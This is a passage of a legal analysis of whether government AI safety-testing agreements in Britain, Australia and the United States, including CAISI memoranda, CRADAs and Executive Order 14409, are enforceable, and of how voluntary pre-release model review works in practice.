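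A second Australian case is relevant to the testing itself. Officials in Papua New Guinea, which Australia then administered, had treated a farmer's cattle as part of a campaign against disease, and the farmer sued over how they did it. The High Court judges found no contract. Australian Contract Law's *Administration of PNG v Leahy* reproduces a passage in which one judge compared the work to a social service and said that a citizen has no contractual claim if the government performs such a service inefficiently. If Australia's AI Safety Institute evaluated an Anthropic model free of charge and missed a serious flaw, a contract claim by Anthropic would probably fail for the same reason.

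### Promises that someone relied on

Estoppel is a rule that can stop a person from going back on a promise or assumption after someone else has relied on it. Suppose AISI hired specialists and bought computing power because Google had promised priority access, and Google then withdrew the access. AISI would have lost money by trusting the promise and would have no contract to sue on.

In England that would probably not be enough. Baird made the same argument as a fallback, since it had built up factories and a workforce around one customer. The judges held that earlier Court of Appeal decisions prevented them from accepting it. Under those decisions, estoppel may give someone a defence, but it does not create a new right to sue except in cases about property, usually land. They added that a promise too vague for a contract would also be too vague for estoppel. One of the three, Lord Justice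 Judge, was tempted to let the case go to trial so that the law could develop, but decided that only the House of Lords (now the Supreme Court) could make such a change.

Estoppel could still help AISI as a defence. If Google DeepMind had told AISI's staff they could run a certain kind of experiment on a model, and then sued them for running it, the staff could rely on what the company had told them.

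Australian law goes further. In *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988), a retailer let a landowner believe that a lease was virtually settled. He knocked down a building and began a new one to suit the retailer, which then backed out. The High Court of Australia held the retailer liable although the parties had never completed a contract. Marks & Spencer's barrister conceded that if this were English law, Baird's claim would have to go to trial. An Australian institute that had spent money preparing for Anthropic's models would have an arguable claim. But it would have to explain why it had relied on a text that its own minister had signed as having no legal effect, and few judges would find that reliance reasonable.

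A company that relies on a government's promise faces an extra difficulty because ministers must remain free to use their powers for the public good. According to the judgment on BAILII, Freddie Laker spent £6 million to £7 million on jumbo jets and crews for a cheap transatlantic air service before the British government stopped it in 1975. He won his case because the minister had exceeded his legal powers, and the money he had spent would not have been enough by itself.

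### Legitimate expectation

If a public body makes someone a clear promise, that person can sometimes enforce it through judicial review, in which judges check whether officials have acted lawfully. English lawyers say that the person has a "legitimate expectation". In the best-known example, *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had told a group of severely disabled patients that they could live in a particular home for as long as they chose, and then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal ruled that the closure was an unfair breach of the promise.

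Such a claim does not require a contract, so the words "not legally binding" would not automatically defeat it. But the promise must be clear and free of relevant qualifications, and a statement that the whole document is voluntary looks like a qualification. Most of the government's undertakings in the DeepMind memorandum, such as its plan to collaborate on AI for science, are also too general to count as clear promises.

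The memorandum's statement that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in procurement is a better candidate for enforcement. Google could cite it if officials later marked the company down because of the memorandum. A rival might also cite it if Google seemed to gain an advantage, although procurement law would probably give either company a stronger claim.

National security can override an expectation that would otherwise succeed. In 1984 the House of Lords accepted that staff at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, would normally have been entitled to be consulted before ministers banned them from joining unions, but it ruled for the government on national security grounds. Ministers could give similar reasons for changing how AISI tests models for hacking or weapons risks.

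Australian courts give companies less protection than British courts do. They may require officials to hear a company before departing from an undertaking, but they do not normally make officials keep it. The government could not use this doctrine against Google or Anthropic in either country, because it binds only public bodies.

### Can a government bind its own future decisions?

Even if a memorandum were a contract, the government might not be bound by all of it. During the First World War, British officials assured a Swedish shipping company that its vessel, the *Amphitrite*, could leave after unloading at a British port. They then refused to let it go, and the company sued. Mr Justice Rowlatt held that there was no valid contract. He said the Crown (roughly, the executive) could bind itself by a commercial contract but could not restrict its future executive action in matters that concern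 the welfare of the state.

The authority of this rule is uncertain. Perry (2015), in *Fetters on Prerogative Powers*, notes that judges have followed it only a few times and that it has many critics. He also thinks the Supreme Court may have undermined it in 2014, in the case of Lindsay Sandiford, a British woman sentenced to death in Indonesia. The Foreign Office had refused to pay for her appeal because of a blanket policy against funding such cases. The court held that ministers may follow a rigid policy when they use the Crown's non-statutory powers. Perry sees little difference between a policy and a contract in this context, so he finds the two decisions hard to reconcile.

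The two cases may conflict less than he suggests, because the Foreign Office wanted to keep to its earlier decision, whereas the wartime government wanted to abandon one. A court can let ministers keep to a policy without letting a company force them to. A 2013 Canadian judgment that Perry describes also made a distinction close to Rowlatt's. The judge held Ontario's government to an agreement with First Nations about a seat on a lottery commission's board, because the agreement was part of a business deal over casino profits.

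A contract to keep a model secure would probably fall on the commercial side of that line. A government promise never to make testing compulsory, or to let a company release a model whatever AISI found, would restrict executive action, and Google could not count on a court to enforce it. None of the published memoranda contains such a promise. The rule protects only the Crown, so a company could not use it to escape its own contract.

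### What a court could order

A court could not use the memorandum to order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or pay damages. It could enforce a separate contract, and it might read the memorandum as background when interpreting that contract. Even then, the government's remedies could be inadequate. Damages compensate for loss, and AISI loses no obvious sum when a model arrives late or not at all. An order to hand over the model would be more useful, but English judges are reluctant to supervise continuing cooperation between unwilling parties. DSIT might also need an American court's help to enforce an order against Google LLC in California.

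A company would also have no contractual remedy against the British government under the memorandum. If it had a separate contract, it could claim damages, but the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 generally prevents English courts from ordering the Crown to perform a contract. They can declare the parties' rights, and governments normally comply. In judicial review, a court could cancel an unlawful decision, such as an unfair one about Google, and order the minister to reconsider it, but it would not usually make the decision itself.

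An Australian court could make equally few orders against Anthropic under the memorandum. Under a binding contract, the company could sue the government for money, though the High Court of Australia noted in the wool case that a claimant cannot enforce such a judgment until Parliament provides the funds.

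## Could a US court enforce the CAISI agreements?

NIST has not published its agreements with AI developers, so outsiders cannot read them to determine whether a court could enforce them. Under US law, a memorandum of understanding with the government can be a contract, in which case the company could sue for money if the government broke it. A court is much less likely to order a developer to hand over an unreleased model, whichever kind of document the company signed.

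### What officials have said about legal force

Journalists have called the agreements non-binding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first two memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements" the day after NIST announced them, but gave no source. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* did not say whether they were binding. It reported that they went deeper than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had made to the Biden administration, because they allowed the government to review models. MeriTalk covered the agreements of May 2026 without mentioning their legal form.

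NIST has not said whether the CAISI agreements are binding. It wrote in 2024 that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for access to new models, and in 2026 that the agreements "enable" government evaluation. Either phrase could describe a contract or a statement of plans. No other official statement appears to settle the question.

The closest official evidence is a NIST table of agreement types, which describes a memorandum of understanding as research cooperation "under a non-binding agreement". That supports Jackson's description, but the table lists memoranda for use with state agencies and public universities, and a different form, the CRADA, for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI therefore either departed from NIST's usual practice or used the word "memorandum" more loosely than the table does.

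Loose use of the terms "memorandum of understanding" and "CRADA" would not be new. In the *Memo for MOU Directors re Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (1987), an official at NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, proposed counting memoranda of understanding as CRADAs to show that the bureau was complying with a recent law on cooperation with industry. The memo was only a proposal, but it shows that the agency has not always treated the two as separate legal categories.

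Elsewhere in the federal research system, Berkeley Lab's *What do I do if I have an MOU for review?* tells staff that memoranda of understanding are aspirational and not legally binding, though the lab's lawyers must still review each one. The Commerce Department's memorandum on AI with the Department of Energy (2024) uses similarly tentative language, stating that the two "intend to collaborate" through visits and exchanges of information. A court would find little to enforce in an agreement with OpenAI that used the same language. But two departments of one government have no reason to write a document they could sue each other over, so their memorandum is a weak guide to what CAISI signed with companies.

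### What makes a contract with the US government

The Public Contracting Institute lists four things a company must prove, taken from *California Federal Bank v. United States* (2001): mutual intent to contract; an offer and an unequivocal acceptance; consideration; and a government representative with actual authority to bind the United States.

American courts judge intent by what the parties wrote and did. A contract doesn't require the parties to say they want to be bound, but clearly saying they don't will usually prevent one. A clause like Britain's "not legally binding" would therefore probably prevent a contract in the United States too. If the CAISI agreements have no such clause, the verbs matter. "The company will provide access two weeks before release" looks like a promise, whereas "the parties intend to explore access" does not.

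Acceptance has to be voluntary. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals (2025) ruled that the Indian Health Service could not bind Tribal Health, a company that staffed a hospital emergency department at Pine Ridge, to a contract the company had never consented to. The board also held that a government official had not validly extended the company's existing contract by emailing the company to keep working at a lower price than that contract required for an extension.

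If an agreement were a contract, the same rule would limit how CAISI could change it. NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 memoranda to reflect directives from the commerce secretary. The secretary can tell CAISI what to ask for, but he cannot add to OpenAI's or Anthropic's duties under a contract without that company's agreement.

Consideration in government contracts is usually money. Graduate School USA's *Contract Formation Principles in Government Contracting* gives the standard example, in which the government promises payment and the contractor promises goods or services. NIST has announced no payments to AI developers. Testing and security advice could still count as consideration for a developer, and American judges, like English ones, do not normally ask whether an exchange is fair. But each side must commit itself to something. If Microsoft had agreed to provide models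 "when it considers this appropriate", it would have made no promise that a court could enforce.

### Who can sign for the government

A company may have to honour a deal made by an employee who only appeared to have the power to make it, but the US government does not have to. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947).

In March 1945, farmers in Idaho applied to a government-owned insurer to cover 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agents that they were replanting 400 of those acres, which had already been sown with winter wheat. The agents replied that the whole crop was insurable, and the insurer accepted the application. After drought destroyed most of the crop in July, the insurer refused to pay for the replanted acres because its published regulations excluded them. The farmers won in the Idaho courts but lost 5–4 in the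 US Supreme Court.

Justice Frankfurter assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay on the same facts. But he wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative has exceeded his authority, even if the representative does not know the limits of that authority. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the official register of regulations. He accepted that people who deal with the government should "turn square corners", but thought the government should do the same.

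OpenAI and Google have less claim to Jackson's sympathy than farmers do, because they can pay lawyers to check who may sign for the government. NIST quoted CAISI's directors in its announcements but did not identify who signed the agreements or the source of their authority. Signing authority is easier to trace for CRADAs. Under the U.S. Coast Guard's *COMDTINST 5700.1*, for example, it passes from the head of the department to the service's commandant and then to its director of finance and procurement. NIST must approve each of its own CRADAs before work begins, according to a page it updated in September 2025 (NIST, 2009).

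If a CAISI director signed a memorandum outside any such process, the government could argue that the director had authority only to describe plans. A more senior official could fix this lack of authority by later approving the deal with knowledge of its terms. The centre's change of name to CAISSI should not matter, because the contracting party would be the United States, not the centre.

The authority rule also makes it hard to prove a contract from the parties' conduct. American judges can infer one that way, as the British court did with the dairy company Müller and its supplier, but all four requirements still apply. The scientists who receive a model and test it normally have no power to commit the government. CAISI's 40 or more completed evaluations are good evidence that developers cooperate with it, but they don't show that anyone with authority promised the developers something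 in return.

### A memorandum that was a contract and still failed

*Total Medical Management v. United States* (1997) is the most useful American case on memoranda because the company established that it had contracts but still lost the case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed when the company sought Supreme Court review, describes the dispute.

From November 1988, an army hospital at Fort Knox signed a series of memoranda with Total Medical Management, a private provider, for the care of soldiers' families. The hospital agreed to pay 75 or 80 percent of the "current CHAMPUS prevailing rate". The regulations of CHAMPUS, the military's health programme for dependants, had based that rate on local doctors' bills. A month before the first memorandum, Congress added a limit that could lower the rate. The hospital paid the lower rate, and the company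 claimed the difference, $52,746.28.

A colonel at the hospital replied that he was not a contracting officer and that the memoranda could not support such a claim. The government's lawyers later argued that the memoranda were not enforceable contracts. The Court of Federal Claims disagreed. It found an offer, acceptance and consideration, and ruled for the company. The appeals court agreed that the memoranda met the basic requirements for a government contract, but held that they were void from the start because they promised more than the regulations allowed. The company received nothing because it had been on notice of the payment rules when it signed.

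The case shows that a contract can bind a government agency even if the agency titled it a memorandum, but CAISI's memoranda are not necessarily contracts. The hospital had promised to pay for specific services according to a formula, and the company had treated patients in return. Officials have not described terms this definite in the AI agreements.

A developer with a valid contract would still have to check that the law allowed CAISI to make its promises, as Total Medical Management should have done. Under a CRADA, for instance, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, services and equipment but not money, so a promise to pay a developer's computing bills would be open to challenge. A promise to cover every loss that followed a leak would also be open to challenge, because federal officials may not commit the government to spend money that Congress has not provided, and the cost of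 losing a frontier model could be very large.

### The forms NIST could use

Under a bare memorandum, either CAISI or the developer could back out without breaching a contract. NIST's table cites a section of its founding law, 15 U.S.C. § 272(b)(4), as the basis for its memoranda, but that section also lets NIST make contracts, so the legal basis is not enough to tell whether a particular memorandum is binding. NIST's *Model Agreements* page offers templates for CRADAs, equipment loans, transfers of materials and data, and non-disclosure agreements, but not for memoranda. CAISI's lawyers therefore probably had more freedom over the wording than they would have had with a CRADA.

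A non-disclosure agreement has a narrower purpose. NIST's *Collaborative Agreements* describes it as a way to transfer confidential knowledge to the agency. If xAI signed one and then gave CAISI a model, the agency would have to keep the protected details secret, but the agreement would not oblige xAI to provide that model or any later one. According to NIST's answers to common questions, a CRADA partner needs no separate non-disclosure agreement because the CRADA already protects its proprietary information. A separate one covering the same tests would therefore suggest that the main agreement is not a CRADA.

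A gratuitous-services agreement lets a federal agency accept unpaid work lawfully. Since 1884, Congress has barred agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies and where another law allows it. Without the ban, an agency could exceed its budget by letting people work without pay, and those people might later ask Congress for the money. The ban does not apply if they agree in writing, before they start, that they will not be paid and will make no claim.

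This could matter to CAISI if a developer's engineers spent weeks helping its staff run a model. A gratuitous-services agreement would stop the developer from billing for that work, but it would not require the engineers to come back for the next model. CAISI would not need a separate agreement of this kind if it used a CRADA, because the CRADA statute, 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, lets the outside partner contribute staff and services.

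### What a CRADA would require

A CRADA is the form most clearly binding on both sides. The National Institutes of Health page *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* describes it as a contractual agreement, and the Coast Guard instruction calls CRADAs "legal, binding agreements". According to NIST's table, the laboratory may contribute facilities and expertise and receive funds or in-kind contributions.

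The specific duties appear in a statement of work. The parties would normally put any deadlines there, such as a date by which Google DeepMind had to supply each new model or a month for CAISI to return its findings. A vague statement of work would weaken the contract considerably, because a judge could order almost nothing under a clause like "The parties will collaborate on evaluations," even in a plainly binding document.

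Much of a standard CRADA concerns inventions, because Congress designed CRADAs to move government research into industry. According to the NIST page from 2009, each side may own what its employees invent, and the company gets the first option to license inventions that NIST's researchers make alone or with the company's. A company that takes a licence must manufacture the resulting products substantially in the United States. CAISI's staff might well devise a new way to test models under such an agreement, but an AI developer is unlikely to have signed one to get a licence.

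Federal laboratories' standard CRADAs usually let either side leave early on written notice, often of about thirty days. A developer that no longer wanted government testing could therefore give notice and leave when the notice period ended, without breaching the contract. Duties about confidentiality and inventions usually continue after the agreement ends.

The liability clauses tend to protect the laboratory. The laboratory usually gives no warranty about its results, so a developer could not easily claim damages if CAISI tested a model and missed a dangerous capability. Companies often promise to cover claims arising from their own use of the research, but the ban on unfunded commitments prevents the laboratory from making a similarly open-ended promise.

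When a dispute arises under a CRADA, the people running the project usually try to settle it first, and then refer it to more senior officials. In an ordinary government purchase, by contrast, the contractor must submit a written claim to a contracting officer before it can sue. A Commerce Department rule, 2 C.F.R. § 1326.970, classes CRADAs as "nonprocurement" transactions. That rule doesn't deal with lawsuits, but the law on purchase disputes doesn't cover every government agreement, according to a Midpage case summary that cites *Coastal Corp. v. United States* (1983). A company with a testing CRADA could therefore probably go to court without a contracting officer's decision, once it had followed the steps in the CRADA.

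### Which form does CAISI use?

CAISI uses CRADAs for some of its work. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces one for research on evaluating AI systems while keeping models and data confidential. CAISI has another with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. The first product of that agreement was a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, and Scale has run the test on about 30 frontier models.

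NIST also used CRADAs for its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group of companies and other organisations. Jackson's list of consortium members includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, three of the five developers that now have testing agreements. NIST and those companies were therefore familiar with CRADAs.

NIST used the term CRADA in the headline of the OpenMined announcement, but no official source appears to use it for any of the testing agreements. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents, which officials call memoranda, are therefore probably not CRADAs. The evidence is thinner for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, whose "agreements" could take any of these forms.

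The nature of the work might explain why CAISI chose memoranda. OpenMined and Scale are helping the government build evaluation tools, which is research and development in the usual sense. Checking a finished model shortly before its release fits a CRADA less well, although NIST's announcements also mention joint research with the developers. NIST said in 2026 that the agreements have "the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI. A loosely worded memorandum would provide that flexibility more easily than a fixed statement of work.

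On this evidence, the OpenAI and Anthropic documents are most likely memoranda that do not legally require access to models, accompanied by binding promises of secrecy, which could be in the memoranda themselves or in separate contracts. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not published the text of its newer scheme either, so that scheme does not help clarify the wording.

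### If the government broke its promise

A company would normally sue the government over a CAISI agreement in the Court of Federal Claims. The government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress permits them, and the Tucker Act of 1887 permits claims for money based on a contract with the United States. The court cannot normally order the government to carry out the contract, so if CAISI stopped testing Anthropic's models, Anthropic could seek damages but could not force it to resume.

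Those losses would probably be small. Anthropic could hire private testers and claim the extra cost, though private testers could not fully replace government experts with classified knowledge. A leaked model would cause far larger losses. In *Spectrum Sciences v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims held the government liable for breaking a CRADA's secrecy terms.

A contract without a price may raise another difficulty. American courts generally presume that a party can recover money when the government breaks a contract, but there are exceptions. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), a State Department employee sued over an alleged breach of confidentiality in mediation. The appeals court ruled that the Court of Federal Claims could not hear the case because the mediation agreement did not contemplate damages. A developer would have a better argument than the employee did, because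 its secrets have obvious commercial value. The government would have a stronger argument under *Higbie* if CAISI had only promised to send feedback.

The government can also change its general policies without compensating every contractor who loses money as a result. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), Horowitz had bought silk from the army, and another part of the government then stopped railways from carrying silk by freight. The price fell before his silk arrived, but the Supreme Court denied him damages because the embargo was a public and general act. The protection has limits. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the government had promised favourable accounting treatment to firms that took over failing savings banks, and the Supreme Court held it liable after Congress withdrew that treatment.

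A general law that reorganised all federal AI testing would resemble the silk embargo. If Congress instead withdrew a specific benefit that CAISI had promised to five named developers, their case would look more like *Winstar*. Even then, each company would need a valid contract and a loss it could prove.

### If a developer withheld a model

The government would sue a developer in a federal district court, where it can ask for damages or a court order. Suppose OpenAI had firmly promised to give the government a model two weeks before release, then released it without notice. The government would have a good claim that OpenAI broke the contract, but would struggle to prove its losses.

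CAISI could claim for wasted preparation, such as computing time it had reserved or specialists it had hired for the test. Its total budget is about $10 million a year, so preparing to test one model could hardly cost more than a fraction of that. The main loss would be knowledge of what the model could do, which would leave officials less time to prepare if it could, for example, help someone break into a power company's network. That knowledge has no market price, and a court would not award damages based on a guess.

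If a criminal then used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital would bear much of the damage. The government would have to prove that testing would have prevented the attack, which is hard because CAISI has no power to delay a release. For tests after release, the government could often buy access at the public price, so it could claim even less. The parties could avoid these problems by agreeing in advance on a reasonable sum for each missed test, but nobody has reported such a clause.

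An order to hand over the model would be more useful to the government than damages. American courts can order a party to perform a contract if money would be an inadequate remedy, and an unreleased model has no substitute. A judge would also consider the public interest, and the government could point to national security. But the government would need an urgent temporary order, because a full trial could take years and the model's release might be days away.

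The judge would also have to know exactly what to order. A developer could comply with an order to "provide access" by giving CAISI the version of the model that customers would get, even if the testers wanted one without safeguards. A useful test can also require the developer's engineers to answer questions and fix technical problems, and courts are reluctant to supervise that kind of cooperation. If the agreement let the developer leave on thirty days' notice, the judge would have little reason to order anything beyond those thirty days.

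A court is likely to order access only if the developer has made a definite promise about an identifiable model and the agreement is still in force. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers are only "asked" to provide models under Executive Order 14409, so the government could not rely on the order instead.

The legal effect of each form would be roughly as follows.

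| Legal form | Enforceable duties of the developer | Enforceable duties of the government | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare memorandum | None | None | None |
| Memorandum that meets the tests for a contract | Any definite promise, such as early access to a named model | Any definite promise that the signing official had authority to make and that the law allows | Money against either side; an order against the developer is possible but unlikely |
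| CRADA | The tasks in the statement of work, usually until the developer gives notice and leaves | The staff, services or facilities it promised, but no payments; secrecy; an option on licences | Money against either side; an order against the developer is possible but unlikely |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Secrecy, if the government also shares information; no duty to provide a model | Secrecy about what the developer shares | Money, if the loss is provable; a court could also order the developer to stop a disclosure |
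| Gratuitous-services agreement | No claim for payment for its help; no duty to help again | Normally none | The government can use the agreement as a defence if the developer asks for payment |

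## What did the US executive order of June 2026 add?

Executive Order 14409 created another way for developers to show the US government an unreleased model, in this case to assess how well the model can hack. It put no legal duty on any company. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, four weeks after NIST announced its latest testing agreements. The official text is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register.

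Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final order cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

### What the order provides

In section 3, Trump gave three officials 60 days to set up the scheme. They were the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and CISA helps defend civilian networks.

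Section 3(a) requires the officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below it, although CAISI tests for chemical weapons risks under its own agreements.

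The order leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. The officials are to "determine the threshold", and the director makes "such a determination", which could mean that the director only sets the threshold. Pillsbury, a law firm, reads the sentence as also letting the director decide whether a particular model meets the threshold. That reading makes more sense, because section 3(b) lets developers ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies, which requires someone to decide about individual models.

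Designation as a covered frontier model has few consequences. It makes a model eligible for the voluntary framework. Trump also told CISA, in section 2 of the order, to help public authorities, rural hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". No developer has to supply a model for the framework or for CISA's work.

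Section 3(b) orders the officials to design the framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it under suitable rules on secrecy, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that will get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

Under section 3(b), the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". That release can come weeks before the public one, although journalists often describe the period as 30 days before public release, as DW did. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, government access could begin on 30 January. The section sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would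 still be within its terms.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. A White House official later described this as a bar on such requirements, which goes further than the text. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from relying on section 3 to impose such a requirement. Section 5(a) expressly preserves the powers that Congress gave them in other laws.

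Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, prevents anyone from using the order to claim a right against the government "or any other person". If officials kept a model for 60 days, the developer could not sue them for exceeding the order's 30-day limit, though it might have a claim under a separate agreement. A hospital that suffered an attack could not rely on the order to sue a developer for skipping the tests.

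The same clause weakens the protection that section 3(c) gives companies. If an official told OpenAI that it needed permission to release a model, OpenAI could not enforce section 3(c) directly in court. It would have to argue under some other law that the official lacked the power to require permission. If the official had only made a phone call, a court might find no formal decision to review.

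### Why the order does not oblige companies

A president can direct executive officials because he supervises them, but he needs authority from the Constitution or an Act of Congress to impose a duty on a private company. In the best-known example, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no such authority when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

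An executive order can bind companies if a statute supports it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of very powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In his June 2026 order, he cited only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and did not invoke a statute that would let officials demand a model.

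The order's wording fits this reading, since officials "shall" develop benchmarks and design a framework through which developers "would be able to" provide access. The president can dismiss an official who ignores the order, but a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in it. A developer could still take on duties by signing an agreement under the framework, but those duties would come from the agreement and would bind the developer only if it met the same tests for a contract as any other deal with the US government.

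### How the framework relates to the CAISI agreements

The officials finished the framework by their deadline, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). A White House official would not say when it would take effect or how the government would disclose results. The administration presented the framework to companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it, so the details come mostly from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

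| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | CAISI, part of the Commerce Department | Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the design; officials from several agencies reportedly carry out reviews |
| Models covered | No published definition | Models above a classified cyber threshold; reportedly closed models only |
| Main risks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Advanced cyber capabilities |
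| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| What companies sign | A separate agreement for each developer | No reported document |
| Participants | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No official list |

CAISI has no stated role in the order. Its parent body, NIST, appears only among the offices that the three lead officials must consult. That puts national security agencies in charge, and some members of Congress object. Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). She is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership.

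The framework seems to have departed from the order, which does not exclude open models. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either feature. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers that make it work, private. Early access may be even more useful to officials when a model is open, because anyone can copy it once it is released.

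Axios reported that companies would also hand over models close to launch, and that access to the models "would be limited" for employees during the 30 days. Nolan took the employees to be the developer's own staff. If she is right, taking part could hinder developers' research, because they use their unreleased models to do it.

The framework is better understood as a parallel scheme to the CAISI agreements than as their successor. The two share a purpose, but the order does not end or amend the agreements, and CAISI's testing covers more kinds of risk and continues after release. Some reporting does treat the framework as the successor. The Next Web, for example, called the May agreements "an early version of the arrangement now being formalised". The two schemes may use the same testers, since CAISI's staff have the most experience of this work in the civilian government. CAISI also carried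 out the extra tests that the administration wanted on an OpenAI model that summer.

No source reports that a company has signed anything under the framework. OpenAI has publicly come closest to joining. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for the company, told CNBC in June that it would sign up, according to Yellow's *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*. But officials had not yet written the framework, so he can only have been describing an intention.

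Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, "agreed to the proposed arrangement". Two days earlier, Forlini (2026) wrote that they "may choose to participate". Both accounts can be right, because a company can accept a scheme's design without promising to submit its next model. It is therefore unclear whether any developer has formally joined, or whether joining involves more than handing over a model.

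### Is voluntary review compulsory in practice?

Critics say companies have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The administration denies that it licenses models. The best test of the two accounts is the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026, although officials had not yet finished the framework.

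OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the administration asked it to limit the release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced that the company was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. OpenAI objected that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", but it accepted the limit because it thought this was the best way to get to a wider release within weeks.

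Reporters described something stricter than a request. Tom's Hardware cited sources who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and warned him not to release the model without prior approval. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. In its own post, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

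CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, thirteen days after the limited preview began. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed the term "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

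The official's answer is legally sound, since no published order required OpenAI to wait and nobody has identified a penalty that it would have faced under Executive Order 14409. But the answer is less convincing as a description of events. OpenAI wanted to release the model widely, the government asked it not to, and the wide release followed only after more government testing. If Lutnick did tell Altman to wait for approval, he was asking for the kind of preclearance that section 3(c) does not authorise.

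OpenAI had also recently seen what the government could do without a developer's consent. On 12 June the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an export control directive, a legal order restricting who may receive sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

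The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export control powers in this way. The directive did not depend on the June order or on any testing agreement. But Lutnick's department administers export controls and houses CAISI, so a developer that receives a request from him has reason to consider what might follow a refusal. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The two situations do differ legally, but two weeks after the directive, OpenAI is unlikely to have felt free to ignore the government.

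Anthropic's experience also counts against calling the tests a licensing system. A company with a licence normally knows it may sell its product, but taking part in voluntary tests gave Anthropic no lasting permission. It had worked with the US government and AISI for weeks before launching Fable 5, yet the government forced it to withdraw the model over what the company understood to be a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic complained partly about this uncertainty, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

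The evidence since August is thinner. In September, the White House asked to review new models before AISI did, but later dropped the request. This suggests that an informal request can affect what developers do even when it harms their relations with an ally. However, the administration pressed Meta in June to accept federal testing but did not order it to. Nobody has reported officials using the finished framework to delay a release.

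Customers could also put pressure on developers to take part. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune that buyers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". If large customers insisted on reviewed models, developers that stayed out would lose sales, whatever the order says about licensing. Developers of open models would be worse off, because they may not be able to submit their models at all. This is still a prediction, and being excluded could equally help them by sparing them the wait.

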